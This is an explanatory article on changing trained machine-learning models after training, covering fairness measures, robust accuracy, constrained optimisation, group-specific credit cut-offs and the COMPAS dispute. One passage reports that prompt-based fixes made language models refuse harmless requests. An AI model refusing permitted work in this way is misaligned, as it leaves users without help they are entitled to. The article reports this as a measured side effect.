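# Trade-offs between fairness, robustness and accuracy when a model is modified after training

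## What can be changed in a trained model and how the effects are measured

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The trained model may be accurate on average and still have serious faults. A credit model may turn down creditworthy people in one group more often than in another, and research on fairness deals with such unequal treatment of groups. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Research on robustness deals with altered inputs of this kind.

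People often discover these faults, or become responsible for them, after the model has been trained. They may then make a *post-hoc modification*, which is a change to the model, its outputs or its inputs after the original training. The change may achieve its purpose but also lower accuracy or worsen a property that nobody was measuring.

### Why people modify a finished model instead of retraining it

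Cost is often the obstacle to retraining large language models. Training costs for frontier models are rising by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The final training run is also only a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released.

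A lender can refit a small credit model in minutes, so the obstacle to changing such a model is more likely to be lack of access. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges buy from vendors to flag students at risk of dropping out. The contracts generally bar a college from seeing or changing the model, so it can work only with the scores it receives and its own records. The researchers simulated those restrictions on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Companies that call a model over the internet face similar restrictions, since the vendor may retrain on its own schedule or supply only predictions, as Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

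New requirements can also take effect after a model is deployed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The Commission's guidelines do not require those providers to retrain a model or make it unlearn data where that is not feasible, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) also gives governance and latency as reasons to modify a model after training, and lists credit, hiring and health care as fields where they apply. A small modification is also easy to log, test and withdraw.

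### Where a change can act

The least intrusive option is *post-processing*, which alters only the model's outputs, for example by moving the score above which a bank grants a loan. The model itself is a *frozen model*, meaning that its weights don't change. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the general form, a "derived predictor" that computes a new decision from the original score (or yes/no prediction) and the person's *protected attribute*. This attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups we compare when measuring fairness. The computation may also include a weighted coin toss. Building the predictor requires past cases with known outcomes, but applying it requires only the score or prediction and the protected attribute. If the score carries little information about who in a group will repay, a derived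 predictor cannot add any.

An operator can also run a second model alongside the original and combine their outputs, for example by averaging the probabilities from a standard classifier and one that resists attack. McConvey and colleagues tried a related approach in one of their six interventions, training surrogate models on the college's own student data because they could not access the vendor's model.

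Anyone who has a model's weights can change them by fine-tuning, which is a further, usually short, round of training on chosen data. Adversarial training means training or fine-tuning on inputs altered to cause errors, so that the model learns to resist them. Other methods edit the model directly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FADE, a method by Kanamori and Arimura that makes a biased decision tree fairer while keeping either its predictions or its shape as close as possible to the original. The survey also reports a search for a set of attention heads to remove from a language model. Attention heads are the components that relate words in a text to one another. Small auxiliary networks estimate how each removal would affect bias and fluency, so the full model doesn't have to be run on every candidate.

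A neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output, and a researcher can shift these while the model runs. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Activation Addition, which finds the direction of the shift by contrasting the activations that different prompts produce. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights the developer has published. An operator can change the prompt without access to the weights, for example by wrapping a user's request in a reminder to answer responsibly. Because a language model can generate different replies to the same request, the operator can also draw several and pass on only the one that a separate scoring model rates highest.

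These options differ in how long they last. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, activation shifts and weight edits on a continuum from temporary to lasting, and gives a method for converting a prompt's effect into a permanent weight edit.

The methods also differ in their side effects. Si and colleagues applied eight methods that need no training to four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changes to the prompt tended to reduce unsafe replies, but could worsen truthfulness and bias and make the model refuse harmless requests. Changes to activations or weights did more to improve truthfulness and reduce bias, but often made the model less useful in general. Changes to how the model picks words brought modest gains and did little damage. Of the 27 earlier papers the researchers reviewed, 22 targeted unsafe outputs or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into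 ignoring its restrictions), and few examined side effects.

### Measuring fairness

All the usual group fairness measures come from the same counts. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each of two groups and later learn who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves | 48 | 18 |
| Would repay, model rejects | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, model approves | 8 | 14 |
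| Would default, model rejects | 32 | 56 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted, here repayment. It is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The model is right about 80 people in A and 74 in B, for an overall accuracy of 77%.

*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Here the model approves 56% of A and 32% of B, a gap of 24 percentage points and a ratio of 32/56, or 0.57. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, and researchers have applied it in other fields. For the gap, Narla follows a common convention, not set by any statute, that a difference below 0.1, or 10 points, is broadly acceptable.

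*Equal opportunity* requires that people whose actual outcome is positive receive positive decisions at the same rate in each group. This true-positive rate is 80% in group A (48 out of 60) and 60% in group B (18 out of 30), a gap of 20 percentage points.

*Equalized odds* requires both true-positive rates and false-positive rates to be equal across groups. The false-positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, which is 20% in both groups (8 out of 40 and 14 out of 70). The model therefore fails equalized odds only because it approves different shares of the people in each group who would repay.

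*Calibration* requires scores to match actual outcome rates in every group. Among people given a score of 70%, for example, the outcome should be true for 70% of those in each group. Suppose the lender gives every approved applicant the same score. Of the 88 people approved, 66 would repay, so a score of 75% is correct for the approved applicants as a whole. But it is too low for A, where 86% of approved applicants would repay, and too high for B, where only 56% would.

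These measures can conflict with each other, and demographic parity can also conflict with accuracy. A perfectly accurate model would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, a gap of 30 points, which is wider than the lender's current gap. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly for this reason. They also observed that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Their own measures, equal opportunity and equalized odds, always permit a perfectly accurate model.

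Now suppose that someone repairs the model so that it approves 24 of the 30 good risks in B and still only 14 of the defaulters. Equalized odds now holds exactly. Approval rates are still 56% and 38%, though, and the share of approved applicants who repay is still 86% in A against 63% in B. The arithmetic leaves no way out. With true-positive rate t, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the share of approved people who repay is

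tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

so if t and f are equal across groups and p is not, the shares must differ unless the model makes no false approvals or approves no good risks at all. McConvey and colleagues cite the general theorem, by Kleinberg and co-authors: when base rates differ, calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity cannot all hold at once. Anybody who modifies a model for fairness is therefore choosing which measure to satisfy.

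A small gap also gives little information about how it was achieved. The lender could reach equal opportunity by rejecting 12 more of A's good risks, which would lower A's rate to 60% and do nothing for B. This is called *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off with no gain to the others. Rejecting everybody would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. A report of the gap therefore has to include the error counts for each group. In the Ontario data, McConvey and colleagues found that the interventions moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of their implementations favoured groups that were already ahead, because the code had used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. The meaning of an error also depends on what the model counts as a "positive". Their model predicts success, so a false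 positive is a struggling student who is predicted to succeed and whom no adviser contacts.

### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly even when an attacker may alter each input within a set limit. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) lists the common ways to measure that limit: the number of coordinates (for an image, pixel values) that change, known as L0; the straight-line distance between the old input and the new, L2; and the largest change to any single coordinate, L∞. Robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the limit and its unit are given, since any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole picture. The survey separates these attacks from natural disturbances, such as the noise in a photograph taken in poor light, and a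 model may withstand one but not the other.

The definition of robustness covers every alteration within the limit, but testers can seldom try them all. Instead, they run an attack algorithm that searches for a damaging alteration to each input, and count the inputs for which it finds none. This tends to overestimate robustness, because a better search may find failures that a weaker one missed. Certified methods avoid this problem by guaranteeing that the label stays the same for every alteration within some range.

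Robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, has two parts. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote it as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

*Natural error* is the share of inputs the model gets wrong before any attack. *Boundary error* is the share it gets right before the attack and wrong after it. The name comes from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer switches. An attack can push an input across the boundary if the input lies closer to it than the attack limit. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 35 of those, natural error is 10% and boundary error is 35%. Together they give a robust error of 45%, so robust accuracy is 55%.

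Zhang and colleagues gave an artificial example in which one of the two parts can be zero while the other is as large as possible. Inputs are spread evenly along a line, the true label alternates between negative and positive from one short interval to the next, and the attacker can move an input by the length of one interval.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
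| Classifier that follows the true labels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier that always answers "positive" | ½ | 0 | ½ |

If an accurate classifier has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach of every input, it can have a higher robust error than a useless classifier that always gives the same answer, because the constant classifier has no boundary for an attack to exploit. Clean and robust accuracy often conflict in real models too, but rarely this severely. Robust error can be split into ordinary classification error and error on correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the boundary. This split shows whether a modification lowered robust error by improving classification or by moving the boundary away from the data. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses the same split and reports that imposing a fairness constraint may reduce the distance between inputs and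 the boundary.

### The Pareto frontier

Comparing models on several measures requires a definition of "better". Suppose that the lender's unmodified model has 23% error and a 20-point gap, and that three modifications are available: P gives 24% error and an 8-point gap, Q gives 25% and 12 points, and R gives 28% and 1 point. Q is worse than P on both measures, so no one who cares only about these two has a reason to pick it. The unmodified model, P and R make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options in which no measure can be improved without worsening another. The data don't determine which of the three to choose. The frontier also depends on which measures are included. If Q had the highest robust accuracy, adding that measure would put Q on the frontier too.

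Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, explains why a constraint can reduce accuracy but need not. A constraint shrinks the set of models one may use, so the best allowed model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, though it can be equally accurate. Many models often have almost the same error but treat groups quite differently, so one of them may meet the constraint with almost no loss of accuracy. Fazelpour includes post-processing in this account, since adjusting thresholds after training is also a choice among allowed predictors. The argument compares only the best model in each set. A model in actual use may fall well short of the best achievable trade-off, and then a modification can improve both accuracy and fairness.

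### Stating a budget and reading its price

Choosing a point on the frontier becomes a definite mathematical problem once somebody sets a *budget*, the largest value of an unwanted quantity that a constraint allows:

minimise loss, subject to gap ≤ budget.

Loss here is any measure of error. The standard way to solve such a problem is to form the Lagrangian, which adds the excess over the budget to the loss, multiplied by a number λ that cannot be negative:

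loss + λ × (gap − budget).

At the solution, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the rate at which the objective would improve if one loosened the constraint's budget slightly.

For example, an adjustment of size s might add 2s² to the error rate and leave a gap of 0.10 − s. If the gap can be at most 0.04, s must be at least 0.06. Larger adjustments add more errors, so the best choice is s = 0.06, which raises the error rate by 2 × 0.0036 = 0.0072, or about seven extra errors per thousand decisions. Setting the derivative of 2s² + λ(0.10 − s − 0.04) with respect to s to zero gives 4s − λ = 0, so the multiplier λ is 0.24.

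Loosening the budget to 0.05 reduces the adjustment to 0.05 and the objective to 0.0050, a decrease of 0.0022. The estimate from the multiplier, 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.0024, is slightly too high because the multiplier itself falls from 0.24 to 0.20 as the budget loosens. The multiplier rises as the budget tightens. Shrinking the gap from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 0.0002 to the objective, while shrinking it from 0.01 to zero adds 0.0038, nineteen times as much. With a budget of 0.10 or more, the constraint does not bind and the multiplier is zero.

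Real models have no such simple formula, so an algorithm has to find λ by trial. It starts at zero, raises λ in proportion to the excess over the budget, lowers it when the model is under the budget, and re-optimises the model as it goes. If each update in the example adds twice the excess, λ takes the values 0, 0.12, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.225 as it approaches 0.24, and s is a quarter of λ at each step.

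A common shortcut is to fix a weight c in advance and minimise loss + c × gap. In the example, c = 0.24 gives the same answer as the budget of 0.04, but finding that value requires solving the budgeted problem first. Suppose that on new data the adjustment adds 4s² to the loss instead of 2s². The old weight now gives s = 0.03 and a gap of 0.07, with no warning. The budget still gives a gap of 0.04, and the corresponding weight doubles to 0.48, which shows that reducing the gap now adds more to the loss.

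Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally against using fixed penalty weights for requirements that are not negotiable. One reason is accountability, since lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible. The other reason is mathematical. When the loss and the gap are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the model's weights, some penalty weight gives the constrained answer. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and a weighted sum can miss whole stretches of the frontier. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x ≈ 0.52, but the frontier is concave, so a weighted sum finds only its ends. Every penalty weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and every weight above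 1 leads to x = 0, which sacrifices far more of the objective than the limit requires.

Ramirez and colleagues also ran a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The Lagrangian method hit it for 15 of the same 20 values used as step sizes, with 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt requires another full training run. The plain Lagrangian method does not converge on the cosine problem, so the multiplier updates need damping. They would still use a penalty for a mild preference with no natural threshold.

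Neither approach guarantees that a limit met on the data used for fitting will hold for new people. Narla found this with a tool that adjusts decision thresholds, in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to agricultural lending. The tool narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2. In each of the other five, it narrowed the gap when Narla either left out very small groups or set the thresholds on data the model had not seen in training. Where the gap started below 0.05, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

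## Credit scores: separate thresholds for each group

A credit score summarises how likely a person is to repay, and a lender can post-process it by moving the cut-off for approval. Hardt and colleagues used credit scores to compare how much several definitions of fairness would cost a lender.

Their data were 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003. The credit bureau TransUnion computes these scores on a scale from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. The researchers needed only aggregate figures for each group: its size, the distribution of its scores, and the share of people at each score who did not default.

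Lenders commonly set a cut-off score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%. Hardt and colleagues therefore modelled a lender that breaks even on an applicant with an 82% chance of not defaulting. This lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much by approving a defaulter as by rejecting someone who would have repaid. The 18% covers default on any of a person's accounts, but the risk on a single new loan was about 2%. They chose the broader outcome because it makes the differences between the fairness measures clearer, so their profit figures illustrate a method rather than estimate a real bank's losses.

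They computed the most profitable cut-offs under five rules.

| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rate among people who would repay, and among people who would default | 80.2% |
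| Demographic parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than other applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this disparity.

### One curve for each group

A *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots two rates for a score at every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, here the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. The vertical axis is the true-positive rate, the share of repayers it approves. The curve starts at the bottom-left corner, where the cut-off is above the highest score and the lender approves nobody. Both rates rise as the cut-off falls, until the lender approves everybody and the curve reaches the top-right corner. If the score separates repayers from defaulters well,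 the curve climbs steeply before it bends to the right. If the score contains no information about who will repay, the curve is a straight diagonal.

Hardt and colleagues drew a separate curve for each racial group. The curve for white applicants was the highest, so the score predicted default less accurately for every minority group, including Asian applicants. A lower curve does not mean that people in that group default more often.

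Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same true-positive rate, which is the height on its curve. A single cut-off generally gives the groups different rates, because the repayers in one group may have lower scores than the repayers in another, so the lender needs a separate cut-off for each group. Each curve rises continuously from zero to one, so the lender can reach any chosen rate in every group without randomizing decisions. The lender then only has to choose the shared rate. The cost is a convex function of that rate, so a simple numerical search finds the best one.

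Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because all groups must be at the same point, matching in both height and horizontal position. The curves may meet only at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Randomised decisions solve this. Suppose the score works worst in one group, and at the best point on that group's curve the lender approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. In a second group, a strict cut-off gives approval rates of 58% for repayers and 4% for defaulters, while a loose one gives 94% and 52%. The lender can approve everyone in the second group above the strict cut-off and a random third of those between the two cut-offs. That adds 12 percentage points to the rate for repayers and 16 to the rate for defaulters, bringing them to 70% and 20%.

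A lender who mixes cut-offs in this way can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal. Equalized odds is possible at any point where all the groups' regions overlap. The best points lie on the upper-left edge of this overlap, which follows whichever group's curve is lowest.

The same method works when the model gives only yes/no predictions, although the losses can be larger. The lender in the earlier example, with 100 applicants in each group, approved 80% of repayers in group A and 60% in group B, and 20% of defaulters in both. No random mixing can raise B's true-positive rate without also approving more of B's defaulters, so the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds lowers A to B's rates. It approves a random 11 in 15 of the A applicants whom the model would approve, and 1 in 15 of those it would reject. This is levelling down, because accuracy falls from 77%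 to 71% and nobody in B is better off. Such a rule can be found by solving a linear program whose four unknowns are the probabilities of approval after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group.

### Why the costs differ

The race-blind rule reduces profit by only 0.7%, because the lender can no longer use the fact that the same score can correspond to slightly different default rates in different groups.

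Equal opportunity costs 7.2%. The lender still ranks people by score within each group and still benefits from the score's greater accuracy among white applicants. Equalized odds costs 19.8%. It removes that benefit because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. It also makes the lender more cautious overall, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

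Demographic parity costs the lender 30.2% of the maximum profit because it requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of repayment. If a smaller share of one group would repay, the lender has to approve applicants below the break-even point in that group, reject profitable applicants in other groups, or do both.

Only part of this order would hold for any data. Equalized odds includes the equal-opportunity requirement, so it can never be more profitable than equal opportunity alone. The position of demographic parity depends on the data. A group's approval rate is tp + f(1 − p), where t is the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and p the base rate. If every group had the same base rate, any rule that satisfied equalized odds would also satisfy demographic parity, so demographic parity would be at least as profitable as equalized odds. Demographic parity comes last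 here because default rates differed among the four groups.

Hardt and colleagues consider the cost to the lender an advantage of their measures. A lender that only maximises profit may find that a small group isn't worth the expense of better prediction, and creditworthy people in that group are then wrongly refused loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group, and where its predictions are poor, it can do this only by also approving more defaulters. The lender then bears the cost of poor prediction, which it can reduce by collecting better data. However, the results for equalized odds show that a lender may also respond to a fairness requirement by lending less.

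### Deriving the cut-offs

The best cut-offs follow from the Lagrangian, once profit is written in terms of each applicant's chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, did this for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial, and the same formula fits lending. If an applicant repays with probability p, approval adds

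p − c

to the expected profit, where c is the break-even probability. With c = 0.82, a repaid loan earns 0.18 and a default loses 0.82, and 0.18p − 0.82(1 − p) is p − 0.82. Without a fairness constraint, the lender should approve everyone whose p is at least c.

Now suppose that group 1 has the higher approval rate, and that a budget limits the gap between the two rates. The groups make up shares w₀ and w₁ of all applicants. Since the lender is maximising profit, the Lagrangian subtracts the price of the gap:

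profit − λ × (approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 0 − budget).

Approving one more applicant changes that group's approval rate in proportion to 1/w, since a single person makes more difference to the rate of a small group. Counting the effect on the gap, an approval contributes

- p − c + λ/w₀ in group 0, and
- p − c − λ/w₁ in group 1.

The lender should approve an applicant whenever this contribution is positive. Group 0's cut-off is therefore c − λ/w₀ and group 1's is c + λ/w₁. With c = 0.82, equal shares and λ = 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.72 and 0.92. The lender approves some applicants in group 0 with an expected loss of up to 0.10, and rejects some in group 1 with an expected profit of up to 0.10.

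The multiplier again measures how much profit would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly. At λ = 0.05, widening the permitted gap by one percentage point would raise profit by about 0.0005 per applicant. For 10,000 applicants, that equals the gain from turning five defaults into repaid loans. The cut-offs also depend on group size. If group 0 made up only 10% of applicants, a λ of 0.01 would be enough to lower its cut-off to 0.72, and group 1's would rise only to 0.83.

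For equal opportunity, the gap is between true-positive rates, so an approval affects it only if the applicant would repay. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay. An approval then contributes

- p − c + λp/π₀ in group 0, and
- p − c − λp/π₁ in group 1.

Setting these to zero gives cut-offs of c/(1 + λ/π₀) and c/(1 − λ/π₁). Suppose the groups are the same size and 60% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 would repay, so that π₀ is 0.3 and π₁ is 0.4. With λ = 0.03, the cut-offs are 0.82/1.1 ≈ 0.75 and 0.82/0.925 ≈ 0.89.

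The two derivations also help explain why demographic parity led to such a large loss. Under demographic parity, approving anyone in group 0 earns the same bonus of λ/w₀, however unlikely they are to repay. Under equal opportunity, the bonus is proportional to p, so it is largest for the applicants most likely to repay.

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derived the same kind of rule for the case where both types of error are weighted equally (c = ½). They proved that as λ rises from zero, the gap in favour of group 1 never widens and the error rate never falls, so the best λ is the smallest one that meets the budget. They also proved that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the budget, so each further equal reduction in the gap raises the error rate by at least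 as much as the one before.

Because the gap changes in only one direction, an operator can find λ by bisection, which starts with a range that must contain the answer and repeatedly halves it. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) worked out such a range, again for c = ½, in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. In the lending example with demographic parity, λ never has to exceed w₁(1 − c), or 0.09, because at that value group 1's cut-off reaches 1 and the lender approves nobody in that group. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome, not the underlying features.

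Credit scores are whole numbers, so many applicants share a score. Moving a cut-off past that score changes the decision for all of them at once, which may overshoot the budget. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule in such cases randomises among the applicants exactly at the cut-off.

### How good the adjusted rule can be

The derivation treats p as the true probability of repayment, but a lender has only an estimate. Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on how much the difference can cost. Let R* be the ideal score, which is the true probability of a positive outcome given all the available features and the protected attribute, and let R̂ be the score that the lender actually has. Y is the true outcome and ℓ measures the loss from a wrong decision. Y* is the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Then some predictor Ŷ, which satisfies equalized odds and uses only R̂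 and the protected attribute, achieves

E ℓ(Ŷ, Y) ≤ E ℓ(Y*, Y) + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*),

where E stands for the average over the population. In words, if the score is close to ideal, adjusting it after training gives a result close to the best fair predictor of any kind. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

The distance d measures how differently R̂ and R* sort people. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of people above the cut-off under R̂ and the share under R*, among either repayers or defaulters in any group. If d is at most 0.02, the adjustment adds at most about 0.057 to the average loss.

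The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, and the constant 2√2 applies when no single error has a loss greater than 1. It also assumes that the lender knows the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes exactly, so it ignores errors from small samples. Nobody knows R*, so a lender cannot calculate d and has to judge its score in other ways. The bound also compares one fair predictor with another, and both may be much less accurate than an unconstrained model. If the score is poor, the guarantee is weak, and retraining might do better. Hardt and colleagues recommend seeking better features and more data first, and adjusting the outputs only when that is no longer possible.

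### The case for a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific cut-offs are the best way to satisfy demographic parity or equal false-positive rates. They also gave the main argument against using them, which is that two people with the same risk can receive different decisions because they belong to different groups. A single cut-off avoids this by holding everyone to the same standard regardless of race, which is a widely held idea of equality.

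The researchers measured the conflict on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using a rule that detains the 30% with the highest estimated risk of violent crime. A single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then found the best rules that removed these differences while still detaining 30% overall.

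| What the rule makes equal | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These differences can appear even if two groups have the same average risk. The number of people detained depends on how many have risks above the cut-off, so a group with more people at the extremes will have more people detained.

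A single cut-off doesn't guarantee fair treatment either, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with a hypothetical case. Suppose that 20% of defendants in each racial group would reoffend, and that a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant can ignore their records and give them all a score of 20%, while using black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the cut-off is the same, but the court detains only black defendants.

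Outcome statistics alone cannot settle such questions. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical joint distributions of outcome, group, best unconstrained score and best score under equalized odds. In the first, the unconstrained score improves its predictions by using group membership or a stand-in, such as the language a person speaks at home. Equalized odds removes what resembles racial profiling. In the second, the score uses only a feature such as income, which affects repayment directly and also differs between groups. Here equalized odds requires an adjustment by race that resembles affirmative action. A test based only on scores, groups and outcomes gives the same result in both situations, so someone has to interpret the features.

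### Calibration and error rates

Equalising one rate also changes others. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of approved applicants who repay gives an identity that holds in any group, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false-positive rate, and p is the base rate. FNR is the false-negative rate, which is one minus the true-positive rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

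Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, the model correctly labels 300 of the 500 people with a positive outcome as positive. Because PPV is 0.6, it also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people with a negative outcome as positive, a false-positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, it correctly labels 180 of 300 people as positive and wrongly labels 120 of 700 as positive, a false-positive rate of 0.17. Making the two rates equal would require PPV or FNR to differ between the groups.

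Chouldechova applied the identity to a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal FNR would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

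If a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty, the gap in false-positive rates produces a gap in penalties. Chouldechova showed that, among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty for a high-risk rating multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With rates of 0.40 and 0.17 and an extra penalty of 12 months, such people in the first group would serve about 2.8 months more on average than those in the second.

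Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group;
- people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

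All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. The main step of the proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x that of people with a negative outcome. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, so the scores must be perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Both results apply to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

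Group-specific cut-offs partly avoid this conflict because they don't change the scores, so scores that were calibrated stay calibrated. But applicants then need a different minimum chance of repaying to be approved in each group. With calibrated scores and cut-offs of 0.72 and 0.92, that minimum is 72% in one group and 92% in the other.

### Keeping calibration by withholding information

Calibration and equalized odds are incompatible when base rates differ, so one option is to keep calibration and equalize only one type of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this after training, and why the result is unattractive.

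Two error rates can be calculated directly from the scores. The generalised false-positive rate is the average score of people with a negative outcome, and the generalised false-negative rate is one minus the average score of people with a positive outcome. The operator chooses an error measure, either one of these rates or a weighted sum of the two, and requires it to be equal in both groups. If the model is already as good as possible for the group with the higher error, the only way to make the groups equal is to make the model worse for the other group.

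The method does this by withholding information. For a random fraction α of people in the better-served group, the operator replaces the individual score with the group's base rate. Calibration survives because people chosen at random have positive outcomes at the base rate on average. The required fraction is

α = (g₁ − g₂)/(g₂ᵇ − g₂),

where g₁ is the cost in the worse-served group, g₂ is the cost in the better-served group, and g₂ᵇ is what the cost in the better-served group would be if everyone in it received the base rate.

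Suppose the base rates are 0.2 in the worse-served group and 0.4 in the better-served group, with generalised false-negative rates of 0.40 and 0.30. Giving everyone in the better-served group a score of 0.4 would raise its false-negative rate to 0.60. Equalising the two rates at 0.40 therefore requires α = 0.10/0.30, so a third of the better-served group lose their individual scores. But with calibrated scores, a group's two error rates rise and fall together, so the better-served group's false-positive rate also rises, from 0.20 to 0.27. The other group's stays at 0.10, and the gap in false-positive rates widens from 10 points to about 17.

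Pleiss and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried the method on predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000. They equalised false-negative rates between women and men and kept the scores calibrated, but the difference in false-positive rates grew and total errors increased. They also compared middle-aged people with seniors in a heart-disease dataset of 906 adults, counting a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted error rates were already almost equal, so the method changed little. This was the only one of their three experiments in which the increase in weighted error was small.

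On COMPAS scores, the method could not equalise false-positive rates. Even if every white defendant had been scored at the white base rate, the average score among defendants who did not reoffend would still have been lower for white defendants than for black defendants. The remaining options were to give up calibration, accept unequal error rates, or improve predictions for black defendants with more data or better features.

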